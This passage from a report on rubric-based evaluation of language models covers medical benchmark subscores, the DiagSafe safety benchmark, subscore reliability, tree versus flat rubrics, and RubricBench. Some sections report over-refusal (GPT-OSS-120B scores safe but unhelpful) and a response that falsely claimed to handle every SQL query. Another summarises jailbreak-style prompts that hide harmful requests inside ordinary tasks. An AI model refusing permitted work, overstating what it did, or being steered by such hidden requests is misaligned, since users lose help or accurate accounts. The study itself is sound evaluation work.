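Over all cases, Gemini 3.1 scored 75.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74.3, so they look interchangeable. But Gemini was 12 points better in work-up and DeepSeek was 14 points better in treatment. GPT-5.1 had the best overall score, 85.6, and still did badly in staging. (The strongest models of late 2026 are not among the 30.)

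The last two columns help a developer decide what to fix. In work-up, models failed almost entirely by leaving things out, such as hepatitis B screening or a baseline hearing test. In staging, they gave wrong answers, for example by misjudging how far the tumour had grown or counting harmless-looking lymph nodes as cancerous. A checklist in the prompt might help with the omissions, but it wouldn't teach a model the staging rules.

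Averages can also make safety problems look rare. In staging, Qwen3.8-27B scored 79.1 for Safety Adherence, yet 90.8% of its responses broke at least one safety criterion. This is possible because a staging case has about seven safety criteria, and most responses failed one or two of them. A hospital would probably care more about the 90.8% figure.

### DiagSafe: 84 labels and a rubric for every prompt

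Safety tests usually report the share of responses that are unsafe, which doesn't show a developer what went wrong. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the failures more precisely with DiagSafe, a benchmark from Tencent and Beijing Normal University.

Li and colleagues started with 204 provisions from public safety guidelines in the European Union, the United States, China and elsewhere. A language model merged these into draft labels, which safety experts revised. The final scheme has 11 broad categories, 34 narrower ones and 84 labels. For example, the broad category for violent and illegal activities contains a narrower one for animal welfare and regulated activities, which has two labels, animal abuse and gambling. Each label has a definition, the principles behind it, and lists of forbidden and permitted behaviour.

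Language models also wrote the 3,489 test prompts, about half in Chinese and half in English. The DiagBase subset has 2,401 prompts, which are either direct harmful requests or well-known tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The other 1,088 form DiagAttack, where the harmful request is part of a complex, ordinary-looking task such as a translation.

Tencent's model Hy3 wrote a rubric for each prompt from the specification of the prompt's label, and a second pass checked and repaired the draft. The rubrics average 4.5 safety criteria each. Each criterion describes one harm that a response to the prompt might cause, along with exemptions such as a clear refusal or general legal information. A response counts as unsafe if it triggers at least one criterion and no exemption applies, so every safety criterion works like a critical one.

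Eight more questions, the same for every prompt, produce a separate usefulness score from 0 to 3. A direct, factually consistent answer gets 3 and a bare refusal gets 1.

Experts reviewed 252 of the rubrics and accepted 251. To test the judging, three experts labelled 236 responses as safe or unsafe without seeing the rubrics, and Li and colleagues took the majority label as correct. They had three models judge the same responses in three ways: with a generic instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe", with the label's policy text added, and with the prompt's own rubric.

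| Judge | Generic instruction | Label's policy | Prompt's rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 84.7% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% |

With the rubric, Hy3 made 11 mistakes instead of 30. Even the small Qwen3.5-9B did better with a rubric than Hy3 did without one. The policy text made little difference, so the judges seem to have needed someone to work out what the policy means for a particular prompt. Classifiers trained to detect unsafe text matched the experts 69% to 87% of the time.

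The judges also agreed more with each other when they used the rubrics, with kappa between pairs of judges ranging from 0.83 to 0.86, compared with 0.56 to 0.77 for the generic instruction. This is weaker evidence, because judges who share a rubric also share its omissions. Hy3 may have an advantage from grading with rubrics it wrote, but the other two judges did not have this advantage and still improved by 5 and 9 points.

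### Which safety failures become locatable

Li and colleagues tested 11 open models without the filters that companies add to their products. Unsafe rates on DiagBase ranged from 2% to 33%. Rates on DiagAttack were 1.9 to 8.4 times as high, and eight models exceeded 40%. Li and colleagues suggest that following instructions competes with refusing harmful ones. Another possibility is that the harmful part is harder for models to detect in a long task.

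The usefulness score distinguishes safe models from models that just refuse. GPT-OSS-120B had low unsafe rates, but most of its usefulness scores were below 1.5. Qwen3.6-27B was unsafe less than 15% of the time in most categories, with usefulness above 2.0. Llama-3.1-8B did badly on both, with an average unsafe rate of 41% and a usefulness of 1.43, so an unhelpful model isn't necessarily safe.

Three models had almost the same overall unsafe rate, between 18.6% and 20.9%, but failed in different categories. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest rate of the three on suicide and self-harm (20.1%, against 13.0% for Kimi-K2.6) and the lowest on weapons of mass destruction and explosives (13.7%). Similar rates in a broad category can also hide differences within it. The three models were within 0.3 points of each other on crime and violence, but 8.3 points apart on its animal welfare subcategory. The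 largest gap was in radiological and nuclear risks, where unsafe rates ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%.

The individual criteria give still more detail. On one prompt about a recreational drug, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the drug sound appealing without enough warning, but gave no instructions for producing it. MiniMax-M3's response triggered all four safety criteria, including those for producing and obtaining the drug. A binary test would label both responses "unsafe", although MiniMax-M3's is much more dangerous.

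### How precise a subscore is

Splitting a total into subscores leaves fewer criteria for each one. If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ independent criteria, the standard error of its score, roughly the typical size of the error due to chance, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When 60% of criteria are passed, the standard error is about 11 points for a subscore based on 20 criteria and 2.4 points for one based on 400. A 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 81% with 20 criteria, or from 55% to 65% with 400. Two subscores based on 20 criteria each would have to differ by about 30 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

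The formula assumes that each criterion is a separate piece of evidence, but criteria on one response are often correlated. For example, doctors determine a cancer's overall stage from the extent of the tumour, the lymph nodes involved and any distant spread, so a response that gets the extent of the tumour wrong may also get the overall stage wrong.

If each response has $m$ criteria with an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For 40 responses with ten criteria each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 400 criteria are equivalent to about 108 independent ones. The standard error rises from 2.4 to 4.7 points.

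Zhang and colleagues account for this with a bootstrap. They drew 1,000 random samples of patients, keeping all of a patient's criteria together, and measured how much the scores varied. In treatment, the 95% ranges for Gemini 3.1 (66.9 to 71.9) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (80.7 to 86.7) are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. In toxicity, the ranges are almost the same. These ranges account only for the choice of patients, and the judge's mistakes add further uncertainty.

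DiagSafe's most striking gap looks less certain by this standard. Radiological and nuclear risks have a single label, and the average label has about 42 prompts. With that many prompts, the 14-point gap between 11.6% and 26.0% would have a standard error of about 8 points, which puts it less than two standard errors from zero. Using the same prompts for every model may make the comparison somewhat more precise. But Li and colleagues picked out the largest gap among 34 categories, and the largest of many gaps tends to be partly luck. HealthBench's theme scores are more reliable because each theme has at least 360 conversations.

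### Whether a subscore adds anything to the total

A precise subscore can still be redundant. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, give two reasons for not reporting a subscore: it is too unreliable to believe, or the total score already contains its information. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed a way to check for both problems at once, and researchers in educational testing now use his method widely.

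Suppose a test covers four subjects, including science. A candidate's true science score is the average they would get over many equivalent science tests. We can estimate it from their observed science score or from their total. The total includes other subjects, but it is less noisy because it rests on more questions. According to Haberman's test, the observed science score has added value only if it estimates the true science score better than the total does.

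The measure of a good estimate is the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE. It is the share of the squared error that an estimate removes, compared with guessing the average for everyone. For the subscore, this equals its reliability, $r_s$. For the total, it equals the total's reliability, $r_x$, multiplied by the squared correlation $\rho^2$ between the true subscore and the true total. So a subscore has added value if

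$$r_s > \rho^2 \, r_x$$

*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) applies this to an American test for prospective primary-school teachers that has 30 questions per subject.

| Subject | PRMSE of the subscore | PRMSE of the total | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 | no |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | yes |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | no |
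| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | no |

The total score predicts a candidate's true science score better than the science score does, even with 30 science questions. Combining the two often gives a better estimate still. One candidate got 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average was 19.4, but had a nearly average total. The estimate of this candidate's true mathematics score is 13.1 from the mathematics score alone, 18.3 from the total alone, and 14.4 from the best combination.

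Subscores based on few questions can be badly misleading. Sinharay and colleagues split the same test into three roughly equivalent forms with ten questions per subject. Of the 6,035 candidates in the lowest quarter for science on one form, 34% were above that level on the second form and 49% on the third. Among 373 candidates who looked strong in science and weak in mathematics, only half scored higher in science than in mathematics on another form. A teacher who gave these candidates extra mathematics lessons would often have been responding to chance differences in their scores.

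Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey of 25 real tests, 16 of which had no subscore with added value. *Calculating the number of marks needed in a subtest*, which seems to draw on the same survey, reports that 16 of 94 subscores were useful. As a rule of thumb, to add value a subscore needs about 20 questions and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85 after correcting for noise.

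For AI benchmarks, the models take the place of the candidates and the criteria replace the questions. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report Haberman's test, but the published cancer scores allow a rough check. Across the 30 models, overall Decision Quality and Status Determination have a correlation of 0.97, so reporting both adds almost no information about how the models compare. Decision Quality and Evidence Faithfulness have a correlation of only 0.50, so faithfulness looks like a separate ability. However, the judge compared worst with the physicians on faithfulness, so some of the separate information may come from the judge's mistakes.

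Thirty models are a small sample for this kind of calculation. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method ignores sampling error. Sinharay shows how to add significance tests in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (2019).

Haberman's test also covers only one use of a subscore, telling candidates apart. If all models did equally badly at staging, the staging score wouldn't help anyone choose between them, but developers would still want to know about it.

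### What a low subscore can mean

A model's lowest subscore isn't necessarily its greatest weakness, since some sets of criteria are harder than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro got its lowest Decision Quality score in staging (52.4), but that was the fourth-best staging score of the 30 models. Its follow-up score was higher (62.8) but ranked only eleventh, so it is weaker in follow-up relative to the other models. It therefore helps to compare a subscore with other models' scores on the same criteria before comparing it with the model's other subscores.

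The scoring rule can also lower one subscore more than another. A wrong decision scores half a point lower than a missing one, and nearly all staging failures are wrong decisions. GPT-5.1 got 29% of its staging decisions wrong and scored 54. If wrong decisions had scored zero, it would have scored about 69, which is still low but much less alarming.

A strict judge has the same effect. Judges are more accurate on some types of criteria than on others, so a low toxicity score may partly reflect the judge's difficulty in grading toxicity criteria.

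The number of criteria also varies. In work-up, each patient has about seven for Decision Quality but only one for Evidence Faithfulness. Fleming-R1-32B, a medical model, scored 48 for faithfulness in work-up, so it failed a single criterion for about half the patients. This may be a serious fault, but it's a narrow basis for calling the model unfaithful in general.

Even when a low subscore is real, it only shows where a model fails. Finding out why requires changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. Zhang and colleagues changed the wording of the question but kept the same records and criteria. Besides the standard question, they tried a vague request to assess the patient and say what to do next, and a detailed list of points to cover.

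The vague request lowered overall Decision Quality in all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points. Work-up scores fell in 88% of comparisons, so many omissions there seem to come from not working out what the task requires, rather than from missing medical knowledge. The detailed list raised Decision Quality in 28 models, though only by a median of 2.2 points. It also lowered Evidence Faithfulness in 28 models, which a developer who checked only Decision Quality would have missed.

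In staging, the detailed list left 62% of the scores unchanged, and the rest went down about as often as up, so unclear instructions are probably not the main problem. The models could be misreading the scan reports or using outdated rules. The benchmark uses a staging system published in 2024, and much of the medical text that models learn from must follow older versions. Running the same cases again with the current rules in the prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

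## A controlled comparison of tree-structured and flat rubrics

PaperBench and Mind2Web 2 both use tree rubrics, but neither tests whether the tree's benefits justify the extra work. A tree might help rubric writers think of criteria they would otherwise miss, help a judge understand the purpose of each criterion, or combine the verdicts into a better total score. A benchmark that uses a tree throughout can't isolate these effects.

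Early evidence for hierarchical rubrics has the same problem. *HD-Eval* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) started from qualities that experts already scored, such as the coherence of a summary. A language model split each quality into up to four narrower ones, then split the most important of those again. GPT-4 scored each text on every item in all three layers, and saw each narrower item together with its parent. A small neural network then learned from human scores how to combine GPT-4's scores. The researchers measured an item's importance by how much the network's predictions worsened when they scrambled that item's scores.

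The table shows the correlation with human scores on three tasks.

| Version | Summaries | Conversations | Sentences written from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers | 0.617 | 0.616 | 0.510 |
| Two layers | 0.611 | 0.600 | 0.470 |
| One layer | 0.576 | 0.535 | 0.448 |
| GPT-4 without splitting | 0.538 | 0.567 | 0.436 |
| Three layers, plain average | 0.555 | 0.600 | 0.406 |

The second and third layers both raised the correlation, but they also added items, so a flat list of the same length might have done just as well. In the last row, a plain average replaces the trained network. On one task, this version did worse than GPT-4 without splitting, so part of the benefit came from learning the weights from people.

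Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, tested the three possible benefits separately. They took 750 conversations from HealthBench and 750 tasks from RubricBench, a dataset of response pairs with human preferences. Both come with flat lists of expert criteria. For each task, the researchers grouped related criteria by hand under broader headings, then grouped the headings in the same way until they had a tree. The leaves are the experts' criteria, so the list and the tree contain the same requirements. However, a tree built from a finished list can't show what the experts would have written if they had started with a tree.

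### Writing the criteria

In the first test, the model GLM-4.7-Flash wrote new rubrics from the task alone. For a flat rubric, it listed all the criteria at once. For a tree, it first named two to eight broad branches. It then split any branch it judged was not yet a single checkable requirement into two to six narrower ones, and repeated this step on the new branches. Two other models judged what share of the experts' criteria each rubric fully covered.

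Building a tree takes many calls to the model, so Qian and colleagues also ran the flat version the same number of times and averaged the results.

| Judge | Flat, one run | Flat, equal calls | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.2% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 42.1% | 41.1% | 43.9% |

With the same number of calls, the tree scored 0.6 points higher than the flat rubric with DeepSeek as judge and 2.8 points higher with Llama. If every task had ten expert criteria, the tree would cover one more criterion in every 16 rubrics under DeepSeek, or in every four under Llama. The choice of judge made a much bigger difference, since the two judges' scores for the same tree rubrics were 13.5 points apart.

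The trees also had a slightly larger share of criteria that were valid and relevant but missing from the experts' lists. With DeepSeek as the judge, these made up 11.5% of the trees' criteria and 9.2% of the flat rubrics'. With Llama, the shares were 27.5% and 25.1%.

Even these small gains may overstate the tree's advantage. Averaging several flat runs doesn't let the flat method benefit from the extra calls, because each run is still scored separately. A tougher test would pool the criteria from all the runs and remove duplicates, and the pooled list would surely cover more. Averaging also shouldn't change the expected coverage, so the rise from 52.2% to 56.8% under DeepSeek is hard to explain. Finally, using the same number of calls doesn't guarantee equally long rubrics, and a longer rubric has more chances to cover an expert's point.

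### Skipping branches and showing the path

The second test used the hand-built trees to see whether structure helps a judge find known faults. Qian and colleagues started from a response that met every criterion and introduced faults with the smallest edits they could, for example by removing a required safety warning. Some edits violated one leaf, some several leaves under the same heading, and some leaves under different headings. They checked that each edit changed the verdicts on the intended leaves and no others, and discarded the cases they couldn't fix. This left 4,389 edited responses.

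The judge was scored harshly, getting credit for a response only if it found every violated leaf and flagged no others.

In flat grading, the judge checked each leaf on its own. In top-down routing, it first picked out the branches that seemed to contain a problem, then checked only the leaves inside them. In path grading, it checked every leaf and was also shown all the headings above that leaf.

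| Judge | Violated leaves | Flat | Top-down routing | Full path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | One | 26.8% | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek | Several, same heading | 11.7% | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek | Several, different headings | 23.9% | 16.4% | 28.2% |
| Llama | One | 33.9% | 32.4% | 37.3% |
| Llama | Several, same heading | 14.2% | 13.7% | 16.5% |
| Llama | Several, different headings | 40.6% | 38.5% | 41.9% |

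Routing was worse than flat grading in all six rows, although the difference in the first row was a single response. If the judge misses a problem at a heading, it is not shown the leaves below, so that one mistake causes it to miss every fault in the branch.

The risk grows when the faults are spread across branches. If a judge recognises a faulty branch 90% of the time and three branches have faults, it will open all three only 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). This fits the largest loss in the table, DeepSeek's 7.5 points on faults under different headings, though Llama lost only 2.2 points on the same kind of edit.

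Another reason for the losses could be that broad criteria are too easy to pass. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen judges compare good and bad answers to HealthBench questions, varying the rubric's level of detail: no rubric, the five general axes, 37 criteria shared between many questions, or the physicians' criteria for each question. The judges were most accurate with the question-specific criteria, and more accurate with the 37 shared criteria than with no rubric. But they often decided that both answers met the coarser criteria, which led to many ties.

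The good answers came from physicians. Dhole and Agichtein produced the bad ones by telling a model to follow rubrics for unrelated questions. This gives question-specific criteria an advantage, because the bad answers were designed to meet the wrong requirements. A real chatbot's mistakes are usually less obvious, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be in practice.

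PaperBench and Mind2Web 2 both avoid the routing problem. PaperBench's judge grades every leaf, and Mind2Web 2 skips leaves only after a failure elsewhere, not because a branch looked fine.

Path grading beat flat grading in all six rows, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. A heading can clarify a short criterion. For example, "states the correct dose" is more specific under the heading "advice for children". The PaperBench judge's prompt similarly includes the requirements above each leaf.

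The longer prompt might have helped regardless of the headings' content. To check this, Qian and colleagues replaced the headings between the root and the leaf with unrelated ones from the same depth and left everything else unchanged. They tested both judges on all three kinds of edit, using two random samples, each containing half the suitable cases, for a total of 12 comparisons. The correct path scored higher in 11 of them, but every gap was under 2 points and the average was about 1.1. The two samples also overlap, so this is weaker evidence than 12 independent tests.

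Showing the path gained 2.6 points on average over flat grading. The meaning of the headings therefore seems to explain less than half of the gain, though the estimate is rough because the shuffled test used only some of the cases. For DeepSeek on single violated leaves, the path added 3.9 points, but unrelated headings worked as well as the correct ones. Something else in the path prompt probably helped there, such as its instruction to think about the leaf's scope.

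### Adding up the verdicts

In the third test, Qian and colleagues kept the leaves and verdicts fixed and changed only the scoring. A model rated each leaf's importance from 1 to 5. Flat scoring used these ratings directly as weights, while tree scoring combined the verdicts level by level.

They also tried both versions with the overlap correction from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026). To reduce double-counting, it gives less weight to criteria whose scores vary together strongly.

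The table shows how often each method gave the higher score to the response people preferred.

| Scoring | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Tree | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Flat, corrected for overlap | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Tree, corrected for overlap | 72.5% | 71.3% |

If the test used all 750 RubricBench pairs, as seems likely, flat scoring beat tree scoring by only about 5 pairs with DeepSeek and 13 with Llama. These gaps are too small to show that trees make scores worse, but they give no evidence that trees improve them.

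Pairwise accuracy can't show whether a tree helps with diagnosis, because it depends only on which response has the higher total score. Suppose a rubric has two leaves on safety and six on style, and the tree gives the two branches equal weight.

| | Safety | Style | Flat score | Tree score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Response B | 0 of 2 | 4 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

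Both methods prefer A, so they get the same credit for pairwise accuracy. But the branch scores also show a developer that B failed on safety and was slightly better on style. Qian and colleagues didn't test whether the branch scores help with diagnosis, that is, whether developers who have them find the right fault more often, or fix it faster, than developers with only the list.

Other weights can improve pairwise accuracy a little. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, had a model compare criteria in pairs and pick the more important one, then calculated weights from these choices. With the same criteria and verdicts, accuracy on RubricBench rose from 77.1% with equal weights to 79.5%, while the overlap correction reached 78.0%. Gains on six benchmarks ranged from 1.3 to 4.2 points, though the researchers chose two of the method's settings separately for each benchmark.

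The scoring rule seems to matter more when the result is a grade than when it is a choice between two responses. In *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026) had a model turn each rubric into a small program that can include gates and caps, such as a maximum score for unsafe responses. On four datasets with reference grades from 1 to 5, the programs gave the exact reference grade 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points more often than a flat weighted average of the same verdicts. On two datasets, however, the flat average was more often within one grade. For choosing the better response in RubricBench pairs, the complete system beat the best alternative by only 0.3 points.

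The rule for combining verdicts can matter even more when the result is a pass or a fail. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) graded security reports with a checklist written by a model. Only 5.6% of the correct reports passed when a report had to meet every criterion. With the same verdicts but one failure allowed, 69.4% passed, though a looser rule presumably lets more flawed reports through too. The small differences between flat and tree scoring apply to weighted averages used to pick a winner, so we can't assume they would also be small for gates or pass marks.

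### Choosing criteria by how they behave

Even a criterion that sounds sensible is useless if every response meets it or if judges interpret it differently. Qian and colleagues therefore looked for criteria that separate responses and that judges agree on.

The simplest approach is to ask the model that writes the rubric for such criteria. The alternative is response-based calibration, which tries out possible revisions of the criteria on sample responses and keeps those that work best. For each task, Qian and colleagues generated six samples: two strong, two medium and two weak. Two judges then scored every sample on every criterion from 1 to 5. The researchers chose between sets of criteria with the formula

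$$U = D - V - 0.10R - 0.02(n-1)$$

where $D$ is how much the scores vary between responses, $V$ is how much they vary between judges, $R$ is the share of pairs of criteria with nearly identical patterns of scores, and $n$ is the number of criteria. The last two terms discourage duplicates and long lists.

The researchers tried calibration both alone and after a model had rejected revisions that lost or distorted something the task required. They then tested the criteria on 750 RubricBench pairs not used in the selection.

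| Method | Variation between responses | Variation between judges | Invalid revisions | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 0.511 | 0.275 | not applicable | 48.1% |
| Asking for good criteria | 0.521 | 0.273 | 0% | 48.4% |
| Calibration alone | 0.545 | 0.251 | 17.8% | 49.0% |
| Check of meaning, then calibration | 0.530 | 0.263 | 0% | 49.9% |

Asking for better criteria barely changed how the criteria behaved. Using calibration alone separated responses the most and reduced disagreement between judges the most, but nearly 18% of the revisions chosen this way were invalid.

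The formula helps explain this, because it rewards variation between responses regardless of which ones score higher. A criterion that favours the weak samples can therefore do as well as one that favours the strong samples. A criterion about something irrelevant but easy to see, such as bullet points, could also score highly. The check of meaning has to filter out both kinds of criteria.

Checking meaning first gave the highest accuracy, but all four results are close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the test of scoring rules, which seems to have used the experts' criteria, accuracy was above 71% throughout. The two tests used different judges, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement from calibration (less than 2 points) looks small next to the gap in accuracy between these model-written criteria and the experts'.

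*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for judging criteria by their effects. The researchers added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics and asked a model which version was better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly for 40% of HealthBench rubrics when it compared the rubric texts, and for 91% when it compared responses written to fit them. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 15% and 76%. Both models did worse than chance when comparing texts, perhaps because a rubric with an extra criterion looks more thorough.

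The full method also looks for unnecessary criteria. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and someone proposes the criterion "checks the options in at least two separate steps". Removing the steps from an answer that has them leaves it with no justification, so the criterion looks useful. The method therefore also writes a good answer that doesn't meet the criterion, such as one pointing out that only 29 isn't divisible by 3, and then adds the two steps. The answer doesn't improve, so the method rejects the criterion.

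### ARTS-Hybrid and its gains

Qian and colleagues combined their findings in a method for writing rubrics called ARTS-Hybrid. It starts from overall quality and splits it into branches. A model rates the importance of each node from 1 to 5, and the method works on the node with the highest priority,

$$P = \text{importance} \times 0.85^{\text{depth}}$$

so an important node deep in the tree can come before a minor one near the top. A node with importance 5 at depth 2 has a priority of 3.6, for example, and one with importance 3 at depth 1 has 2.6.

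If a node is a single checkable requirement, it becomes a leaf. Otherwise, the model suggests several ways to split it. The method discards splits that fail a semantic check. It then uses a modified version of the formula above to choose one of the rest, based on how its criteria behave on six sample responses. Finally, it checks the whole set of criteria for gaps and duplicates.

Qian and colleagues use the tree to find the criteria and then drop it for scoring, which is consistent with their results. The finished rubric is a flat list with a weight for each leaf of the tree.

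In one example, a student asks about an author's purpose, which phrases reveal it, and how the text connects to Chapter One and the Prologue earlier in the book. An ordinary rubric put both connections in one criterion and required complete sentences, which the question didn't ask for. ARTS-Hybrid gave each connection its own criterion and dropped the complete-sentence requirement. But it also included one criterion about supporting the Chapter One connection with details and another about supporting the connections with evidence. These overlap, so even the final check doesn't remove all double counting.

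The next table compares how often the method and its competitors picked the preferred response.

| Benchmark | No rubric | Best other rubric method | ARTS-Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 63.1% | 63.7% | 64.3% |
| RM-Bench Chat | 61.2% | 62.8% | 64.3% |
| RewardBench Chat | 87.2% | 86.9% | 89.4% |
| RewardBench Chat-Hard | 58.1% | 65.8% | 68.2% |
| RewardBench 2 Precise-IF | 52.9% | 56.3% | 55.6% |
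| RewardBench 2 Focus | 79.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% |

ARTS-Hybrid came first on five of the six benchmarks, but it never led the best alternative by more than 2.4 points. The percentages for JudgeBench and RM-Bench Chat are consistent with sets of 350 and 129 pairs, in which case it led by only two pairs on each. Its 10-point gain over using no rubric on Chat-Hard is more impressive.

The check of meaning contributes more to accuracy than calibration does. Removing the check lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks tested, by 1.5 to 14 points, while removing calibration lowered it on three of them, by 0.6 to 6.2 points, and raised it by 0.5 points on Focus. Calibration also requires a lot of scoring, because two judges must each score six responses before the rubric is used, which makes 12 scores for each criterion under consideration.

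To avoid this cost, Qian and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write similar rubrics directly. Its accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 69.1% to 69.4%, which is one more correct pair out of 350.

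## RubricBench and RIFT: faults in the rubric itself

Rubrics written by experts are expensive, as HealthBench and PaperBench showed. Researchers who train a model on thousands of prompts need thousands of rubrics, so they usually ask a language model to write them, but these rubrics can be poor. In the experiments on tree rubrics, judges chose the better response far less often with model-written criteria than with experts' criteria.

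Two projects from 2026 examine the rubric separately from the judge. RubricBench measures how much accuracy a judge loses when a model writes the rubric, and RIFT classifies the faults in rubrics.

### How models write rubrics

The easiest method is to give a model the prompt and ask for a list of criteria. The model then has to predict which mistakes are likely without seeing any responses.

Other methods supply sample responses. According to Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics, some systems collect the steps that several successful attempts share, since a lucky shortcut is unlikely to appear in all of them. Contrastive methods show the model a good and a bad response and ask how they differ. Some systems start from records of past failures, or from documents such as court judgments and academic survey papers.

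Refinement methods test a draft rubric's criteria on responses, then split, reword or remove the ones that don't work. ARTS-Hybrid, which builds a tree, is one of these methods. Some researchers revise the rubric while a model is training on it.

In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write criteria for four datasets of conversations, summaries and other texts. On average, 78% of the models' criteria matched a human one when the models saw only the task, 70% when they also saw example inputs, and 77% when they saw good and bad outputs as well. The extra material helped some models but didn't raise the average.

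The human criteria in this study were broad qualities such as coherence, and each list covered a whole dataset. Models can evidently name the general qualities of good writing. RubricBench is harder because each set of criteria has to fit a single prompt.

### RubricBench: the same judge with different criteria

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of responses from existing datasets in which one response was already marked as better. They kept a pair if it met at least one of three conditions:

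- The prompt has several requirements, including unstated ones. For example, an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon.
- The worse response looks better, because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has neater formatting, or sounds more confident.
- The pair involves at least two kinds of faulty reasoning, such as an invented step, which the researchers looked for with the help of judge models.

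Nine experts then wrote the reference criteria. Two of them worked on each prompt independently, without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer merged their lists, kept only the criteria with consensus, and removed overlaps. Each criterion is a yes/no question about one requirement, and most rubrics have four to six.

Each judge compared the responses using no rubric, using a rubric it had written from the prompt, and using the experts' rubric. The table covers five of the seven judges and shows how often each picked the better response.

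| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Experts' rubric | Gain over own rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |

The 27% gap that Zhang and colleagues describe is a difference in percentage points. Across all seven judges, the gain ranged from 22.1 to 28.3 points and averaged 26.2. The relative improvement was 37% to 57%.

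Human graders did badly with generated criteria too. On a sample of 100 pairs, two graders picked the right response 92% of the time with the experts' criteria and 61% of the time with criteria written by Gemini. This is good evidence that the generated criteria are at fault, and not only the judges' ability to apply them.

Sampling more rubrics or revising them further didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, and extra rounds of revision changed its accuracy by about a point. Yet Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two randomly chosen expert criteria.

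The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini did worse than chance, because the researchers deliberately kept many pairs in which the worse response looks better. A judge that already does well on easier pairs has less to gain from good criteria. The strongest models of late 2026 may also write better rubrics than those tested, although Gemini 3 Pro's gap was only slightly smaller than GPT-4o-mini's.

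### What generated rubrics leave out

Zhang and colleagues compared the rubrics from five automatic methods with the experts' rubrics. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria. The best method, CheckEval, starts from broad criteria that people chose.

Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the experts' rubrics. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, which seems too harsh because the experts listed only essential requirements, so a sensible extra criterion also counts as one. The study of tree rubrics found some sensible extras.

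Many generated criteria seem unnecessary, however. Claude Haiku 4.5, rating criteria individually, gave the lowest necessity rating to 17.9% of the generated ones and 10.1% of the experts'. It also rated the wording as extremely strict in 12.8% of the generated criteria and 7.7% of the experts'.

The most damaging omissions concern whether the model should do the task as asked. One user wanted code to convert every possible SQL query to another system's format. The experts required the response to admit that handling all cases is unrealistic. The generated rubric instead required particular programming tools, so the judge preferred a response that falsely claimed to handle every query.

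Another user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years without giving an interest rate. The experts wanted the response to ask for the rate, while the generated rubric rewarded a calculation with an assumed 3%. The experts' choice is also debatable, since a calculation that states its assumption could be useful. Physicians grading HealthBench disagreed most often in cases like this, where the user had left something out.

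The gap between generated rubrics and the experts' rubrics is largest for safety. Judges picked the better response in 25% to 39% of the safety pairs with generated rubrics, compared with 89% to 95% with the experts' rubrics. A model that turns a harmful request into a checklist tends to list what the user asked for, so a correct refusal fails nearly every item.

### When a rubric is worse than none

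In RubricBench, a judge's own rubric helped a little. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* found that such rubrics made judging worse on two other benchmarks, JudgeBench and PPE. The JudgeBench set used here has 350 difficult pairs of GPT-4o responses on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. PPE has about 10,200 pairs with preferences from users of a public chatbot site.

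| Criteria given to the judge | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
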